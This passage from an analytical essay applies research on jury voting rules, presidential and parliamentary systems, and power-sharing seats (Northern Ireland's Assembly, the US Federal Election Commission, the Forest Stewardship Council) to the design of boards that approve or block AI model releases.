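The calculation also assumes that members vote according to their own assessment. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that a unanimity rule can give members a reason not to.

On a jury of twelve that must be unanimous to convict, a juror who leans towards innocence can change the result only if the other eleven all vote guilty. In that case, eleven people who saw the evidence think the defendant is guilty, which gives her good reason to doubt her own impression, so she may vote guilty too. The other jurors can reason in the same way, so a guilty vote no longer shows that a juror found the evidence convincing. The jury can then convict an innocent person even though several jurors had doubts.

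The same can happen on the release committee. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, both errors are equally bad, each member's private assessment is right 70% of the time, and members cannot talk before they vote. If release requires unanimity, the theory predicts that a member with an unfavourable assessment will still vote for release about 70% of the time.

| Rule for release | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
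|---|---|---|
| Four of seven | 13% | 13% |
| Unanimity, if members vote according to their own assessment | 0.02% | 92% |
| Unanimity, if members reason strategically | 19% | 48% |

When members vote strategically, unanimity does worse than majority rule on both errors. A larger committee would not solve this, because as the number of members grows, the share of dangerous models released approaches about 23% under unanimity and zero under majority rule.

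*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), by Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, tested whether real people reason this way. Groups of three or six did a jury-like task under majority rule or unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many people voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to the theory, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

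One likely reason is that people make mistakes and don't all follow the same strategy. Under unanimity a single vote to acquit prevents a conviction, so a few jurors who vote to acquit by accident or because of their own information are enough to protect the defendant. The experiment supports the claim that a veto changes how people vote, but not that juries convict more innocent people under unanimity.

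Discussion may also reduce the problem. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* added communication and mistrials to the theory. As summarised in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016), its results show that unanimity can make good use of jurors' information in two situations. In one, both verdicts require unanimity and a mistrial does no harm, though the jury may have to vote repeatedly. In the other, jurors talk before voting, but this works fully only if they have very similar preferences. Real jurors do talk, and few juries hang. Members of a release committee also talk, but an investor and a safety expert may weigh the two errors so differently that each has a reason to slant what they tell the other.

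### Majority rule with a veto

Under unanimity, a member with mild doubts cannot vote against a proposal without blocking it. Bouton and colleagues study a rule that lets each member approve, object or veto, and a proposal passes if enough members approve and nobody vetoes it. A seven-member committee that needs four approvals would release a model with five approvals and two objections, but a single veto would block the release.

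Bouton and colleagues illustrate the advantage of majority rule with a veto over unanimity using three members who must decide whether to adopt a reform. The reform is equally likely to be good or bad, and each member privately receives a report that is right two-thirds of the time. The group does best by adopting the reform when at least two reports are favourable, which gives the right answer 74% of the time. Under majority rule with a veto, members with unfavourable reports object and nobody needs the veto, so the group achieves that 74%. Under unanimity, members with unfavourable reports sometimes go along with the others instead of objecting, and the group is right only 65% of the time. That is 88% of the best possible accuracy, which appears to be what Bouton and colleagues mean when they put unanimity's success at about 88%.

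Some members might oppose the reform whatever the reports say, because it would harm them. They can block it under either unanimity or majority rule with a veto, so switching from the first to the second doesn't hurt them. Bouton and colleagues prove that when the other members weigh the two errors alike, the switch leaves nobody worse off, even after members learn what their own reports say.

In their model, a member should always veto if an unfavourable report is strong enough to outweigh favourable reports from everyone else. Suppose a favourable report is twice as likely for a safe AI model as for a dangerous one. On a committee of seven, a warning outweighs six such reports if it is at least 2^6, or 64, times as likely for a dangerous AI model as for a safe one. A vague worry would not meet that standard, but seeing the AI model give working instructions for a weapon might. When every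 warning is that strong, the two rules lead to the same decisions.

In the experiments reported in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), Bouton and colleagues found that majority rule with a veto did better than unanimity, and that the theory predicted behaviour fairly well. The advantage is not guaranteed. If members expect everyone else to behave as they would under unanimity, they may do the same, although Bouton and colleagues consider this less likely. The rule helps most when members share a goal but cannot exchange information quickly and honestly before the vote.

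Bouton and colleagues point out that the argument also applies to strict consensus, because members face the same choice as under unanimity. The UN Security Council already lets its five permanent members choose between the two kinds of opposition, abstaining and voting against. The EU uses a version of the rule in foreign policy.

To protect minorities of two or more members, a group could pass a proposal if a majority approves and no more than a set number of members register a strong objection. Bouton and colleagues suggest this rule but don't prove that it works. If the release committee allowed one strong objection, a single mistaken or self-interested member couldn't block a safe model.

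All of these rules favor the status quo, which may not be the cautious option. If models ship unless the committee refuses them, a manager with a veto could force a launch by vetoing the refusal.

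## What presidential and parliamentary systems show

If a chief executive and a safety board can each block the other, they may stay deadlocked until one of them leaves. National constitutions differ on whether anyone can force one side out early, and political scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether this difference affects how long democracies survive. Their evidence comes only from countries, so any lesson for AI boards is an inference.

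### Two ways to form a government

In a parliamentary system, such as India's, voters elect a legislature, and the government stays in office only while it keeps the legislature's confidence. If a majority passes a vote of no confidence, the parties form another government from the same legislature or, if they can't, voters elect a new legislature.

In a presidential system, like that of the United States, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, and both serve fixed terms. The legislature cannot remove a president merely because most of its members oppose the president's policies. Some countries, including France, combine an elected president with a prime minister who needs the legislature's support to stay in office.

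According to Cheibub's *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007), the political scientists Alfred Stepan and Cindy Skach described the relationship between the executive and the legislature as "mutual dependence" in parliamentary systems and "mutual independence" in presidential ones. Independence means that each branch can stay in office despite a dispute with the other.

### Linz's route from deadlock to dictatorship

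Juan Linz argued in an essay written in 1985 that presidential systems are worse at sustaining democracy than parliamentary ones. Mainwaring and Shugart (1993), in *Juan Linz, Presidentialism, and Democracy*, summarise his case and accept most of it.

Linz began with the rival claims to legitimacy that a president and a legislature can make. Suppose a president wins on a promise to sell the railways, while voters give the legislature to parties that promised to keep them public. Both can say that the people chose them, and Linz wrote that "no democratic principle exists to resolve disputes" over which of them is right. In a parliamentary system, the government's authority comes from the legislature, so a majority that wants a different policy can install a different government.

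Fixed terms then prolong the dispute. A president who has lost nearly all support usually stays until the term ends, and bans on re-election often force popular presidents to leave. Linz thought such bans also encouraged presidents to rush through badly prepared policies.

Presidential elections raise the stakes because only one candidate can win, and the losing side must wait four or five years for another chance at executive power. Parties in a parliamentary system can share a cabinet, so even a small one may get a share of that power. Linz also thought that presidents, who both represent the whole nation and run the government, tend to become intolerant of opposition.

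These features lead to the collapse of democracy into dictatorship, which is the national equivalent of an oversight body breaking down. A president whose party lacks a majority has little reason to build a coalition, because he keeps his job without one. Other parties have little reason to help him, because they can oppose him without bringing down the government. The president and the legislature block each other's plans, and neither can lawfully replace the other. Eventually one of them, or the army, breaks the constitution to end the deadlock.

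### How much more often presidential democracies collapse

Presidential democracies have shorter lives than parliamentary ones. *Democratic Institutions and Regime Survival* (Cheibub and Limongi, 2002) reports that between 1946 and 1999, one in 23 presidential democracies collapsed per year on average, compared with one in 58 parliamentary democracies. Cheibub later extended the data to 2002 and put the yearly chance of collapse at 4.16% for presidential democracies and 1.71% for parliamentary ones. If those risks stayed constant, the expected lives would be 24 and 58 years, and about 35% of presidential democracies would collapse within ten years, compared with 16% of parliamentary ones.

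Mainwaring and Shugart compared the number of democracies that had lasted at least 25 years with the number that had broken down since 1945. They report a success rate of 22.6% for presidential systems and 58.1% for parliamentary ones. Their own list of lasting democracies has only four presidential systems and 24 parliamentary ones, which would make the rates about 13% and 56%, still a large gap.

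But the two groups of countries differ in much more than their constitutions. Nearly every attempt at presidential democracy has been in a poorer country, and the United States is the main exception. Mainwaring and Shugart found only eight developing countries that had been democratic for the previous 25 years, five of them parliamentary and three presidential. The parliamentary lead is much smaller in this group, although they note that parliamentary systems in Africa and Asia often faced worse conditions than presidential ones in Latin America.

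But poverty doesn't explain the whole gap. Cheibub and Limongi report that about one in eight democracies in very poor countries collapses each year under either system. In richer countries, though, parliamentary democracies consistently last longer. They survive economic crises at least as well as presidential democracies survive periods of growth. Adam Przeworski and colleagues found in 2000 that the gap also remained when they compared democracies that had emerged from the same kind of dictatorship.

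### Whether deadlock causes the collapses

Linz's explanation holds only if deadlock is common in presidential systems and makes collapse more likely. Many researchers had assumed that deadlock occurs whenever the president's party lacks a majority. *Divided Government, Deadlock and the Survival of Presidents and Presidential Regimes* (Cheibub 1999) showed that deadlock also depends on the rules for vetoing bills.

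Let *P* be the share of seats held by the president's party and *O* the share held by a united opposition. A bill needs *M* percent of the votes to pass and *V* percent to override a veto. Deadlock can occur when

*M* ≤ *O* < *V*

because the opposition can then pass its own bills but cannot save them from the president. Most presidential constitutions require at least two-thirds to override a veto. In a single chamber of 100 seats, a president whose party has 55 seats can pass his own programme. One whose party has 40 can veto the opposition's bills but cannot pass his own, so deadlock is possible. If his party has only 30, the opposition has enough votes to override him. A very weak president therefore causes less deadlock than a moderately weak one.

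If two chambers must each override a veto separately, the president needs more than a third of the seats in only one of them to protect his veto. By this measure, deadlock was possible under about 62% of divided governments in purely presidential systems.

Cheibub and Limongi then compared how often presidential democracies collapsed in different situations between 1946 and 1996.

| Situation in a presidential democracy | Yearly chance of collapse |
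|---|---|
| Deadlock possible | 3.8% |
| Deadlock not possible | 3.2% |
| President's party lacks a majority | 4.6% |
| President's party has a majority | 2.9% |
| Parties in the cabinet together lack a majority | 3.9% |
| Parties in the cabinet together have a majority | 3.8% |

Deadlock was possible in about a third of the years but barely raised the risk to democracy. Cheibub and Limongi conclude that there is "no empirical basis" for the belief that deadlock, or the lack of a presidential majority, endangers democracy.

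There were too few collapses to support so firm a conclusion. The percentages imply about nine collapses in 238 years when deadlock was possible and 15 in 472 years when it wasn't. The data could look like this whether deadlock doubled the risk or made no difference. The larger gap between presidents with and without a majority of their own could also be due to chance, since there were only about 13 collapses in each group.

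The measure also records when deadlock was possible, not when it happened. It treats the opposition as a single bloc, though some opposition parties may be willing to bargain with the president. A president who wins over a few opposition members counts as deadlocked even if he passes everything he wants.

Other steps in Linz's argument also look weaker. Cheibub found that presidents form coalitions less often than prime ministers do, but more often than Linz's theory predicts. Presidents whose governments lacked a majority were about as successful at passing their bills as those with majority coalitions. Parliamentary systems don't always produce majorities either. Minority governments held office 22% of the time in parliamentary democracies between 1946 and 1999. Cheibub and Limongi cite work by Kaare Strøm showing that such governments are not necessarily a sign of instability, because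 parties may expect more influence outside the cabinet than inside it.

### Military dictatorship as an alternative explanation

Cheibub argues that presidential democracies have shorter lives because they tend to exist in countries where any democracy would be fragile, not because of deadlock. Democracies collapse more often after military dictatorships than after civilian ones, and presidential democracies are more likely to follow military dictatorships. On this view, switching to a parliamentary system would not make a democracy more likely to survive.

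*Measuring the Presidential Risk Factor* (Terry, 2008) reproduces the results of Cheibub's statistical model, which estimates the chance that a democracy collapses in a given year, controlling for average income. The first version of the model implies that a presidential constitution would raise a parliamentary democracy's yearly risk from 2% to about 3.8%. When the model also accounts for whether the previous dictatorship was military, this effect shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points and is no longer statistically significant. A military past alone would raise the same 2% risk to about 6.5%.

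Terry objects that the data mix two kinds of democracy. After the Cold War, foreign pressure led some governments to hold elections even though their main political groups had never settled how to share power. Sierra Leone is in the data as a presidential democracy from 1996 until 1997, when insurgents overthrew the president. Its constitution could hardly have made much difference, and including many such cases would hide any effect that constitutions have elsewhere.

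When Terry reran the model on democracies that began before the end of the Cold War, the presidential effect returned. It would raise a 2% yearly risk to about 5.4%, even after accounting for a military past. He found no effect in democracies that began later, but that group contained only 222 country-years, compared with 2,204 in the earlier group.

The result for the earlier group is borderline, with a p-value of 0.052 on a one-sided test, which considers only whether presidential systems are riskier. A two-sided test would double that value. A method better suited to rare events gave a stronger result (p = 0.028, also one-sided). The paper is a preliminary draft, and Terry assumes that democracies born after the Cold War were less firmly rooted but doesn't measure this for each country. Still, the paper shows that Cheibub's finding depends partly on which countries and years the model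 includes.

Some young democracies survive because they have become secure, while others are still fragile and have been lucky. Ordinary survival statistics cannot tell them apart, so *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (Svolik, 2008) estimates separately how likely a democracy is to become secure and when an insecure one collapses. The type of executive, the level of economic development and the country's authoritarian past all affected how likely a democracy was to become secure, but not when an insecure one collapsed, which was linked only to recessions.

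This partly supports the critics of presidentialism, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that deadlock triggers collapse. If it did, insecure presidential democracies should fall sooner than insecure parliamentary ones. More recent research has focused on elected leaders who gradually dismantle democracy, and has found that democracies resist this better when their courts can restrain the executive. A leader who can dismantle those restraints faces too few obstacles, which is almost the opposite of deadlock.

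### Winner-take-all stakes in both systems

Terry agrees that Cheibub's evidence weakens the argument about deadlock, but points out that it doesn't address Linz's separate claim about winner-take-all stakes. A losing party may reject an election because it gets nothing from accepting the result, even if the winner governs without deadlock.

His model shows how this could happen. Two parties compete for control of the government, which is worth 1 per term. A constitution can give party *i* a fixed share *a*ᵢ whatever the result, a further share that grows with its vote *s*ᵢ, and a bonus *c* for winning a majority. Leaving out the cost of campaigning, its payoff for the term is

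*D*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *b* × *s*ᵢ + *c* (if *s*ᵢ is above one half)

where the fixed shares, *b* and *c* add up to 1. The loser compares this payoff, plus what it expects from future elections, with its chance of seizing everything by force, minus the cost of fighting.

Suppose the parties are equally likely to win a fight or any future election, each vote splits 60–40, and a payoff one term later is worth 10% less. Fighting is then worth 5 minus its cost, and the future under democracy is worth 4.5.

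| How the constitution divides power | Loser's payoff this term | The loser accepts the result if fighting costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0 | 0.5 |
| In proportion to votes | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fixed equal shares | 0.5 | 0 |

In the model, a winner-take-all constitution survives only if fighting would cause fairly large losses. The model leaves out deadlock, so it cannot show whether sharing power would make decisions harder to reach.

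It is also unclear whether presidential systems are more winner-take-all than parliamentary ones. Mainwaring and Shugart argue that Westminster systems, the parliamentary type associated with Britain, are more winner-take-all than presidential systems. In a Westminster system, one disciplined party usually wins a majority of seats and forms the whole cabinet, so it controls both the government and the legislature. In a presidential system, the party that loses the presidency may still control the legislature and can use it to extract concessions. Linz (1990) conceded, in a reply to his critic Donald Horowitz, that he had left out many varieties of parliamentary government and some ways of electing a president.

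Comparing presidential with parliamentary countries is a poor test of winner-take-all rules, because both groups include some constitutions that concentrate power and others that divide it. Mainwaring and Shugart favour presidents with weak powers over legislation, and warn that switching to parliamentary government could make matters worse in countries whose parties can't get their members to vote together.

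### Replacing a blocked executive early

Unlike presidential systems, parliamentary systems let the legislature lawfully replace an executive over a policy disagreement, without proving misconduct or waiting for a term to end. Many prime ministers can respond by calling an election, which puts their own jobs at risk along with those of the legislators who oppose them.

Removing a prime minister helps only if another majority can form. Parties may agree that she should go but disagree about who should replace her. Cheibub and Limongi note that deadlock in parliamentary systems can take the form of one short-lived government after another, with no stable majority even after new elections. Germany's constitution guards against this by letting the legislature remove a chancellor only if it elects a successor in the same vote.

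Early removal may also make losing easier to accept. Przeworski, whose argument Terry quotes, pointed out that the losers in a parliamentary system may get another chance before a full term ends. If a party values a future prize 10% less for each year it has to wait, a prize two years away keeps 81% of its value, while one five years away keeps 59%.

The survival statistics don't isolate the effect of early removal because they compare whole constitutions, which also differ in how they elect governments and in who can veto bills. Linz's explanation for why early removal should prevent collapse is plausible, but the evidence that deadlock causes collapse is weak.

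### What transfers to boards that oversee AI

An AI company resembles a parliamentary system if its board can dismiss the chief executive at any time by majority vote. It is more like a presidential system if a safety body and the chief executive draw their authority from different sources and neither can remove the other. For example, a trust might choose the safety body's members while investors choose the chief executive. The trust could then claim to speak for the public, and the investors for the owners. If they disagreed about a release, no agreed principle would settle whose claim counted for more.

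Cheibub's method for finding deadlocks applies almost unchanged to AI release bodies, because it depends on votes and thresholds rather than anything specific to countries. Suppose a seven-member committee can block a model's release with four votes, but the chief executive can veto that decision unless five members vote to override. The two sides deadlock only when exactly four members oppose the release. If an override took six votes, they would also deadlock when five members opposed it. If the company releases models by default, the chief executive wins all of these deadlocks.

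The threshold for removal also matters. If the committee could dismiss the chief executive only with five votes, a majority of four still could not break a deadlock. In most parliamentary systems, the same majority that can defeat a bill can also bring down the government, so a prime minister cannot defy it for long. A company that lets its safety body dismiss the chief executive, but sets a much higher threshold for dismissal than for other decisions, has only partly adopted the parliamentary solution.

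Anthropic's trust, which can act against a chief executive only through the directors it elects, is closer to an electorate than to a legislature.

Fixed terms are more attractive for overseers than Linz's argument suggests. They would prevent a chief executive from dismissing a board member who objects to a launch, but they would also sometimes protect a member who does the job badly. The case for protecting the chief executive from the overseers is much weaker. A company could therefore give overseers fixed terms and let them remove the chief executive. If the chief executive can also dismiss the overseers, the two powers are less balanced than they look, because dismissing the overseers does not trigger an election that the chief executive might lose too.

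The timing of elections may also affect deadlock. In Cheibub and Limongi's data, deadlock was possible in 28% of years in countries that elected the president and legislature together, and in 44% of years elsewhere. A company might likewise see fewer conflicts if the same people appointed its safety board and its chief executive at the same time. But this would probably be because they chose overseers who already agreed with the chief executive, which would defeat the purpose of the board.

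Much of the rest does not transfer to AI companies. Companies have no armies, and a military past is the main rival explanation for the collapse of presidential democracies. They also have no disciplined parties that can promise a block of votes in return for a place in government. Most importantly, a parliamentary crisis can end with a vote whose result both sides accept, but employees, investors, trustees and the public have no agreed way to vote together on who should run an AI company. Dismissing a chief executive can therefore move a conflict elsewhere instead of ending it, as happened in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days.

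Researchers measured whether democracies survived for decades, but an AI board may have to decide about a model within weeks. Survival is also a poor measure of whether a board does its job, because a board could last for years without stopping any dangerous release, or collapse after refusing a dangerous model and still have done what it was meant to do.

The same comparison among AI boards would also face Cheibub's selection problem. Companies may be more likely to create powerful safety boards when their founders, staff and investors already distrust one another. If those boards broke down more often than weak ones, the cause might be that earlier distrust rather than the boards' powers.

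## Seats shared between rival groups

A founder who doesn't want one side to control an oversight body can reserve seats for each rival group. The seats can be proportional, or each group can have the same number (parity seating). Under either arrangement, a group's power also depends on the voting threshold and on which groups vote together. The evidence on shared seats comes from governments, an American election regulator and a forest certification scheme, so applying it to AI boards is an inference.

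### Why a share of seats is not a share of power

If three groups hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51, no group can win alone but any two can win together. The group with 2 votes is therefore as useful a partner as either group with 49.

The Banzhaf index measures this by counting how often each group is critical to a winning combination, meaning that the combination would lose without it. Here, both groups are critical in each of the three pairs. When all three groups vote together, none is critical, because any two of them would win without the third. That makes six critical positions, two for each group, so each has a third of the power.

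A group can also have votes but no power to change the result. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, give the example of Luxembourg in the council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, from 1958 to 1972. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

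The same problem can affect a large minority. A group with 40% of the seats loses every majority vote if the other 60% always vote together. The table applies the index to a nine-member AI board on which companies, civil society groups and government representatives each vote as a bloc.

| Seats for companies, civil society and government | Votes needed | Who can pass a motion | Shares of power |
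|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 2 | 5 | Companies alone | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 5, 2, 2 | 6 | Companies with either other group | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 5, 2, 2 | 8 | Only all three groups together | 33% each |
| 4, 4, 1 | 5 | Any two groups | 33% each |
| 3, 3, 3 | 5 | Any two groups | 33% each |

The index compares groups under one rule, and Felsenthal and Machover warn against using it to compare different rules. For that they recommend Lionel Penrose's older measure, the chance that a voter can change the result if everyone votes by tossing a coin. If any two of the board's three groups can win, each group has a 50% chance of changing the result. If all three must agree, the chance falls to 25%, although the groups' relative power is still equal. If refusing a model takes the same agreement as releasing it, the board never deadlocks when two groups are enough, but it deadlocks on 75% of coin-toss votes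 when all three must agree.

Real groups don't vote at random. If the two groups with 49 votes never cooperate, the group with 2 decides every question. If the small group always sides with the same large group, the other large group loses every time. The index describes the opportunities a rule creates before anyone knows who will ally with whom. Founders are in roughly that position when they write a charter.

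### The case for mutual vetoes

A group that expects to lose every vote gains little from its seats except information and a chance to persuade. It may therefore ask for a veto over the matters it cares about most.

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the best-known case for such arrangements. In 1977 he described how some deeply divided countries, including the Netherlands, Belgium and Switzerland, had stayed democratic. Their main groups governed together in a grand coalition, could veto threats to their vital interests, ran many of their own affairs, and held seats and public jobs in proportion to their size. He later argued for a broader model, "consensus democracy", which spreads power widely but still takes votes. After comparing 36 countries, he concluded that consensus democracies represented minorities better than majoritarian ones and managed their economies at least as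 well.

Lijphart argues in part that sharing power makes losing an election easier to accept, as in Terry's model of winner-take-all stakes. Leaders who must bargain with each other may also come to trust each other.

Critics reply that guaranteed shares preserve the divisions that existed when the rules were written. Politicians then have little reason to seek support outside their own group, and new parties struggle to enter. Voters also find it hard to remove a government that includes everyone. Others question whether sharing power causes cooperation, because groups that already cooperate may be the ones that agree to share power. Among the cases usually linked to Lijphart's model, power sharing succeeded in India and South Africa but failed in Lebanon and Cyprus.

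### Which kinds of power-sharing go with survival

Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, tested this dispute on the world's democracies from 1975 to 2015, 37 of which broke down. They separated three kinds of power-sharing:

- Inclusive power-sharing guarantees groups a part in decisions, for example through reserved seats, compulsory coalitions or mutual vetoes.
- Dispersive power-sharing divides authority, usually between regions, as in a federal state.
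- Constraining power-sharing limits what anyone in office can do, for example through independent courts and protection of religious freedom.

They scored countries on 19 formal rules and tested whether the scores predicted that a democracy would still exist five years later. The main sample had 2,259 observations, each covering one country in one year, and the model controlled for income, ethnic divisions and past breakdowns, among other things. On average, a democracy had a 95.1% chance of surviving the next five years. A one-standard-deviation increase in constraining power-sharing raised that to 97.5%, which about halves the risk of collapse. Inclusive and dispersive power-sharing had no significant effect.

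The results differed in countries that had ended a civil war within the previous ten years. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile on constraining rules raised the chance of survival by 20.9%, and the same move on inclusive rules raised it by 8.3%. For dispersive rules, the move lowered the chance by 19.7%. Graham and colleagues suggest that guaranteed places matter most when rival leaders fear for their safety, while regional power can help them prepare to fight again.

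The post-war finding rests on 31 periods of democracy. Only two of the post-war democracies with above-average inclusive scores broke down, so a few more collapses could have changed the finding. Countries also don't adopt these rules at random. Graham and colleagues tried to account for this, partly by using colonial history to predict which rules a country would have, but no such method removes the problem entirely.

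The result on vetoes is the most useful for oversight bodies. Graham and colleagues separately measured legislative checks on the executive and found that these had no effect. They infer that the benefit comes from particular protections, not from having more veto holders. But their inclusive score combines mutual vetoes with reserved seats and compulsory coalitions, so it does not isolate the effect of a mutual veto.

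### Northern Ireland's Assembly

The 1998 Belfast/Good Friday Agreement created an assembly shared between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Each member registers as unionist, nationalist or other. A simple majority settles most questions, but some require "cross-community support". *Judicialising the legislative process* (Deb, 2021) describes two forms this can take. Parallel consent requires a majority of the members voting, including majorities of both unionists and nationalists. A weighted majority requires 60% of the members voting, including at least 40% of unionists and 40% of nationalists.

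Thirty members can extend this requirement to any other vote by signing a "petition of concern", which raises the threshold for passing a motion but doesn't defeat it by itself.

The Assembly elected in 2022 had 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. If all 90 members vote on a motion after a petition, and every nationalist, every "other" and 14 unionists support it, the motion fails with 74% of the vote because 14 is only 38% of the unionists. It would pass with one more unionist. Twenty-three unionists, about a quarter of the Assembly, can therefore block a motion that everyone else supports. The 18 others have no such power, so a motion that they all oppose and both blocs support passes with 80%.

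Members had tabled 159 petitions by October 2019. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the motion failed because the largest unionist party, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), had used a petition. The veto protected the status quo only until 2019, when the UK Parliament legislated for same-sex marriage while the Assembly was not functioning.

Critics called the petition unfair, a brake on legislation and open to abuse, according to *Petitions of Concern*, a paper on possible reforms. In 2015 the DUP could meet the 30-signature requirement alone. The Assembly shrank from 108 members to 90 in 2017, and no party has since won 30 seats. Under the amended *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, the signatories must come from more than one party, and 30 members must also confirm the petition after a waiting period. The reform was also supposed to exclude motions without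 legal or procedural effect, but as of January 2026 the Assembly had still not introduced the necessary standing orders, according to *O'Toole* (2026), a statement by the SDLP, the opposition party.

The Assembly's two recent breakdowns had a different cause, the joint office held by the First Minister and deputy First Minister. The leading unionist party nominates one and the leading nationalist party nominates the other. If either resigns, the other loses office too, and no new executive can form until both parties nominate someone.

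Martin McGuinness of the nationalist party Sinn Féin resigned as deputy First Minister in January 2017, during a scandal over a renewable heating scheme. His party refused to replace him, and the two sides did not restore the executive until January 2020. In February 2022 the DUP's First Minister resigned in protest at post-Brexit trade rules, and the party stayed out of government until February 2024. People often call both periods suspensions, although the UK government did not formally suspend the institutions as it had in 2002.

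The power to withhold a minister can stop the whole government, whereas a petition of concern can cause deadlock on only one question. The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* gave parties more time to fill ministerial posts, with an initial six weeks and up to three six-week extensions. The second breakdown still lasted two years. A longer deadline helps parties that want a deal, but the DUP was staying out of government to press for changes to the trade rules.

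The research organisation Pivotal (2022) told a parliamentary inquiry that the institutions could work if the two largest parties were committed to them, and that this mattered more than reforming the rules. This is plausible, since the same rules have produced both working governments and periods when offices were left vacant. But the rules also affect how committed the parties are, because a party that can shut down the government by leaving can threaten to do so whenever it is losing an argument.

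### The US Federal Election Commission

Congress created the Federal Election Commission after the Watergate scandal to enforce campaign finance law. At most three of its six seats can go to members of one party. The commission needs four votes to open an investigation, approve a penalty or issue formal advice, so neither party can use it against the other without at least one vote from outside the party.

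If the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to investigate a campaign, no investigation takes place. Three sympathetic commissioners can therefore protect a campaign even if the other three think it clearly broke the law.

In 2017, Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, published a count of split votes. Commissioners failed to reach a majority of four on 2.9% of substantive enforcement votes in cases closed in 2006, and on 30% in cases closed in 2016. The threshold was the same in both years, so it cannot explain the rise by itself. A more likely explanation is that the parties had moved further apart on how strictly to regulate political spending, and chose commissioners who shared their views.

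Ravel took part in these disputes, and her count leaves out routine business, on which commissioners agree more often. Defenders of the rule also argue that a split is not a failure, because an agency that polices elections should not punish a politician when half its members see no violation.

Vacancies did more damage than split votes. One Republican commissioner resigned in January 2025, President Trump removed the Democratic chair weeks later, and another Republican had resigned by the end of April, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). That left three commissioners, one short of a quorum. A third Republican left in October 2025.

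In the 12 months before it lost its quorum, the commission closed 180 enforcement cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had since resolved no cases and approved no new penalties, and that its backlog had risen from 154 cases to 307 in a year. In July 2026, two members of Congress asked the commission to help stop AI chatbots from giving voters false information about the midterm elections. A commissioner replied that the commission could not proceed.

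On 1 December 2026, a Senate committee voted along party lines to advance two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*. The commission then had only two members, both Democrats, and nearly a third of its backlog was close to a five-year legal time limit. If the full Senate confirms both nominees, the commission will have four members and will still need four votes to act. Any one commissioner could then block a decision, so restoring the quorum could make deadlocks more common than they were with six members.

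A limit on each party's seats does not guarantee that anyone fills them. The Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, has four seats, and each party can hold at most two. In July 2026, Trump dismissed the two Democrats, and the remaining Republican resigned, leaving the commission empty, according to NHPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026).

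### The Forest Stewardship Council's three chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private organisation founded in 1993, sets standards for certifying timber and paper. Each member belongs to an economic, social or environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the vote, divided equally between members from the global North and South. A motion at the general assembly needs majority support in every chamber to pass.

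The three-chamber rule protects each chamber far better than its third of the vote would. If the FSC counted only the total vote and required two-thirds, the economic and environmental chambers could together outvote a united social chamber. Under the three-chamber rule, half of one chamber can block a motion with only a sixth of the total voting weight.

Even so, members have passed contested motions. In 2014 they voted to protect intact forest landscapes, which are large areas of undisturbed forest. They then spent years arguing over how to apply the decision, and Greenpeace International left the FSC in 2018. A motion can win in all three chambers because each interprets it differently, which delays the disagreement until someone has to write the detailed rules.

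A dispute over cleared forests ended in a more specific bargain. The FSC had generally refused to certify plantations that replaced natural forest after November 1994. In 2017 members asked for a new approach, and in 2022 they agreed to move the cut-off date to the end of 2020. Companies responsible for clearing forest between those dates could seek certification if they repaired environmental damage and compensated for social harm. The other chambers thus secured obligations that these companies would not otherwise have had. Critics could still call this dilution, because it opened the label to companies that the old rule had excluded.

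These motions show that three groups with vetoes can agree on difficult questions, although agreement can take years. Timber companies have a reason to compromise, because the label is worth less if environmental groups reject it. An AI company that can sell its model without a board's approval has less reason to compromise.

### A board with seats for companies, civil society and government

On an AI board like the one in the table, giving civil society two of nine seats would guarantee it a hearing but not influence. If companies had five seats and decisions needed five votes, they could ignore everyone else. If each group had equal seats and decisions needed a majority, any two groups could act together, so companies and government could repeatedly outvote civil society. A three-chamber rule would prevent that but cause more deadlocks.

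The vetoes would again favour whichever group preferred the default outcome. If models shipped unless the board refused them, the companies could veto any refusal, much as three FEC commissioners can block enforcement against a campaign. A founder who wanted caution could require all three groups to approve a dangerous release but let any two order a pause.

The charter would also have to deal with empty seats. If a quorum required someone from every group, the companies could shut the board down by withdrawing their representatives, and a government could do the same by appointing nobody. Counting only the filled seats would keep the board working but could remove a group's protection just when somebody had forced its members out. A safer arrangement might let an independent body temporarily fill any seat left empty for a fixed period, provided the group could still choose a permanent replacement.

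Reserved seats also require someone to decide who belongs to each group. A child-safety charity and a free-speech organisation would both count as civil society, though they may disagree with each other about a model more sharply than either disagrees with its developer. People who fit none of the three groups, such as independent researchers or users in other countries, could end up like the "others" in Northern Ireland, who can vote but have no bloc veto.

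A founder could instead set some protections that none of the three groups can change, such as a requirement that an independent laboratory test every model before release. This is closest to the constraining rules that Graham and colleagues linked to democratic survival, though nobody has tested whether the finding applies to companies. The board could still deadlock over whether to release a model, but no group could trade away the test to get a deal.

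## Consensus in standards bodies and stakeholder forums

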